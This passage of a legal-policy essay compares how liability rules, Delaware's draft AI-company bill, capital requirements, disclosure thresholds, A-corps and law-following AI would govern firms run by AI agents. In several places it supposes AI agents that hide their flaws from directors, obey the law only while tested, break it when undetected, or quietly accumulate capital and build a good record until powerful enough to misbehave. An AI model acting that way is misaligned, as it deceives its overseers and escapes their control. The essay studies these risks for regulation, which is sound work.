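Another rule holds the signer liable. Before an American company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, and investors can sue the directors who signed it if it contains a serious falsehood. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court held that a director's liability did not depend on whether he had read or understood the document. To avoid liability, he generally had to show that he had made a reasonable investigation.

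A legislature could extend this liability to harm caused by any decision a director approves. If it kept the defence of reasonable investigation, courts would again have to examine how each director reviewed the recommendations, though the directors would carry the burden of proof. If it dropped the defence, a court would need only the director's name and proof that the decision caused the harm. But Firm A's director would then pay as much as Firm B's, even for a flaw she had looked for and missed.

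Liability without a defence could still give Firm B's director a reason to read recommendations. Suppose each one costs him $3 of his time to read, and one in 10,000 would cause a customer $200,000 of damage. The table shows how much he would save on average by reading one.

| Situation | Chance of a harmful flaw | Chance that reading catches it | Most he can lose | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
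| He can pay in full | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | $200,000 | $12.00 |
| He has few assets | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | $20,000 | $1.20 |
| He trusts the AI too much | 1 in 100,000, he believes | 60% | $200,000 | $1.20 |
| The AI hides its flaws | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $1.00 |

Reading is worth $3 of his time only in the first case. In the last case, he may not know that the AI is deceiving him, so he might read everything and still miss 19 out of 20 flaws.

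*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives similar reasons for not relying on liability alone: capable AI agents may hide what they have done, victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss, and companies can shield their assets from claims.

### What Delaware would presume an AI knows

Liability for fraud and many other wrongs depends on what somebody knew or intended. Suppose Firm B's AI agent has a supplier's report that a pan's handle melts at 180°C, but advertises the pan as ovenproof. The director has read neither the report nor the advertisement, so no human at Firm B has knowingly lied.

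Section 81-103 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill would deal with this gap for AICs. A court would presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact the agent possesses, retains or could derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

The court would therefore examine the software instead of the director's mind. It could easily establish that the agent had the report about the handle. It would have much more trouble settling what the agent "can derive", because a model trained on a large part of the internet could work out an enormous number of facts that nobody has asked it about.

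The draft also leaves unclear whether an AIC could rebut the presumption by proving that its agent had not made the connection. One subsection calls this knowledge "presumed", which usually allows rebuttal, and another calls it "deemed", which usually does not.

The presumption covers the agent and the AIC but not the member that owns the AIC, so a director acting for the member could still plead ignorance. It also would not affect Firm B as an ordinary corporation. A legislature could extend the presumption to every company that uses an AI agent, which would treat Firm A and Firm B alike.

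### Minimum capital and reports triggered by size

A minimum capital requirement gives a director with few assets more to lose. If Firm B had to hold $100,000 that a successful claim could take, reading a recommendation would save its director at least $6 on average, so he would have a reason to read it. A director with only $20,000 would have to find an investor or stay out of the business.

An authority can check compliance with this requirement using bank statements and accounts. Delaware's draft also lets creditors enforce the member's duty to supply missing capital. An AIC could not pay out profits if that would leave it with too little capital, and the Court of Chancery could dissolve an undercapitalised AIC.

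Other rules apply when a transaction or holding reaches a certain size. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and investors must disclose holdings of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. These duties are the same whether a person or an AI chose the transaction. The authority has to verify amounts, dates and names.

The obvious way to stay under a disclosure threshold is to split the purchase. Three companies could each buy 4% of a listed company and together hold 12%. American law treats investors who act together as a group, so the three would have to disclose their holdings if they had agreed to buy together. But the companies might belong to three strangers who each approve the same AI agent's recommendations without reading them. The authority would then have to find out who is really choosing the shares to decide whether there is one investor or three,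 and the threshold was meant to make that inquiry unnecessary.

### An owner for every AI

Arbel and colleagues divide this problem in two. "Thin" identity ties each act of an AI system to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into separate agents, each with coherent goals, so that penalties reach the right one. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either gets her way, punishing one will not deter them, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

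Their solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. The founder registers the A-corp and discloses its owners. Later changes of ownership take effect only once they are on the public record.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key for signing the A-corp's acts.
3. The manager can give other AI systems limited permissions, such as spending up to $100.
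4. Anyone dealing with the A-corp checks the signature and permission against a public registry, which takes a fraction of a second.

The registry provides thin identity by linking an act to an owner. Owners would normally risk only their investment, but courts could make them pay more if the A-corp had too little capital, mixed its money with theirs or served as a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because they think it pointless to punish people for harm they had no practical way to prevent.

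They expect thick identity to develop without anyone looking inside the software. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal. A manager that shares its key with a system pursuing different goals may lose both, and A-corps that often make this mistake will run out of money.

This prediction assumes that AI systems respond to gains and losses much as companies do. Arbel and colleagues support it with examples of AI agents working around obstacles and with an interactive simulation of legal incentives. This evidence is suggestive but falls far short of showing how thousands of A-corps would behave.

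They think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant dealings with the public, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. People acting for themselves would not need credentials. If Firm B's AI agent places each order after the director clicks "approve", it is acting on his behalf and needs credentials, just as Firm A's agent does. If the directors type the orders into suppliers' websites themselves, both firms could claim the exemption.

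The distinction would then depend on who sends an order, not who decided on it. The sender is easier to establish than whether a director paid attention, but a supplier still cannot see who it is, because an order without credentials could come from a person or from an AI agent breaking the rule.

### Software that refuses to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would regulate the software itself. They want AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law when they expect to get away with it. Making users liable would give a henchman a reason to be careful, but mainly about violations that somebody could detect and trace.

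Developers would not have to translate every statute into code, because today's models can read and reason about laws. The agents would have their own legal duties but would not need legal rights. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers harm to others, and do not insist that agents obey every law perfectly.

The law could require those who develop, possess, deploy or use the agents to ensure compliance. For high-stakes work, an agent would have to pass a test before being deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about requiring such tests in government, where legal immunities often weaken liability, and are unsure when the requirement would be justified elsewhere.

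One test could cover both firms, since they use the same AI agent. The agent should refuse if Firm B's director tells it to fix prices with a rival or leave income off the tax return, whether or not he reads its recommendations.

The test is the weak point, because an agent might obey the law only while someone was examining it. The director could also replace an approved agent with an openly available model that had its safeguards removed.

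### If the AI only trades lawfully

Now suppose Firm B's AI agent quietly builds up money by reinvesting every profit, keeps the director content and never breaks a law.

| Rule | What an authority has to verify | Effect on lawful accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| The company answers for its AI | That the act came from its system | None until harm occurs, then assigns blame |
| The signer is liable | Who signed, and what harm followed | None until harm occurs, then assigns blame |
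| Delaware's presumptions | What the agent had or could derive | None until a dispute, then helps assign blame |
| Minimum capital | Cash, assets and debts | Slows small companies |
| Reports triggered by size | Amounts, and which holders act together | Exposes the money, but not who controls it |
| A-corps | Signatures and registered owners | Exposes AI management if the company registers |
| Law-following agents | How the agent behaves in tests | No direct limit, but supports honest reporting |

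A minimum capital requirement slows a company less as it grows. A requirement to keep $100,000 in cash ties up two-thirds of the money of a company with $150,000, but only 0.2% of the money of a company with $50 million. Delaware's limit on paying out profits also keeps money inside the company, which protects creditors but doesn't stop an AI from accumulating capital.

Tax slows a company's growth at any size. Without tax, a company that earns 20% a year and reinvests everything doubles its money in about 3.8 years. With the 21% federal corporate tax, it takes about 4.7 years. But competitors run by people pay the same tax, so the tax would not stop an AI-run company from outgrowing them.

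Delaware's draft forbids one AIC from owning another and dissolves any AIC that has no member, so every AIC would need a member that isn't an AIC. But that member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and Bayern's technique is meant to produce an LLC with no human in control. The committee that admits companies to the sandbox would have to notice when a member is such an LLC.

Arbel and colleagues accept that successful A-corps would accumulate resources, but reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They also suggest that voters could bar AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as its record of trustworthiness improved. That cap would slow accumulation directly, but an AI could still build an excellent record by behaving well until it had enough power to misbehave.

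Their answer to that danger is that courts could confiscate a misbehaving A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would help stop it because they profit from a stable legal order. This may work against one company of moderate size, but it is less reassuring if a company is already too powerful for a court to control, or if many A-corps run on the same model and share its faults.

In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that technical and commercial infrastructure already constrains harmful behaviour by AI agents. Banks must identify their customers, card companies screen merchants, and software providers authenticate users. An AI system with no human or company behind it would struggle to open an account or keep renting computers.

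Arbel and colleagues reply that such checks have gaps because an AI agent can present false credentials, some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and others want secrecy themselves. A defender of the existing checks could answer that human criminals exploit the same gaps, and that a company becomes harder to overlook as its tax payments and shareholdings grow. Luna's shop also lost money, so there is little early sign of runaway wealth, although one shop is weak evidence about later systems.

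Firm B is a harder case for this view because it does not need a gap. Its director passes every identity check honestly. A defender could say that the money is therefore his to withdraw whenever he likes. Arbel and colleagues agree that an owner who disliked an AI's aims could take out all the money and close the company, but add that if the company was doing well, he might sensibly let the AI spend some of it on its own goals. A bank that checked his identity would have no reason to object.
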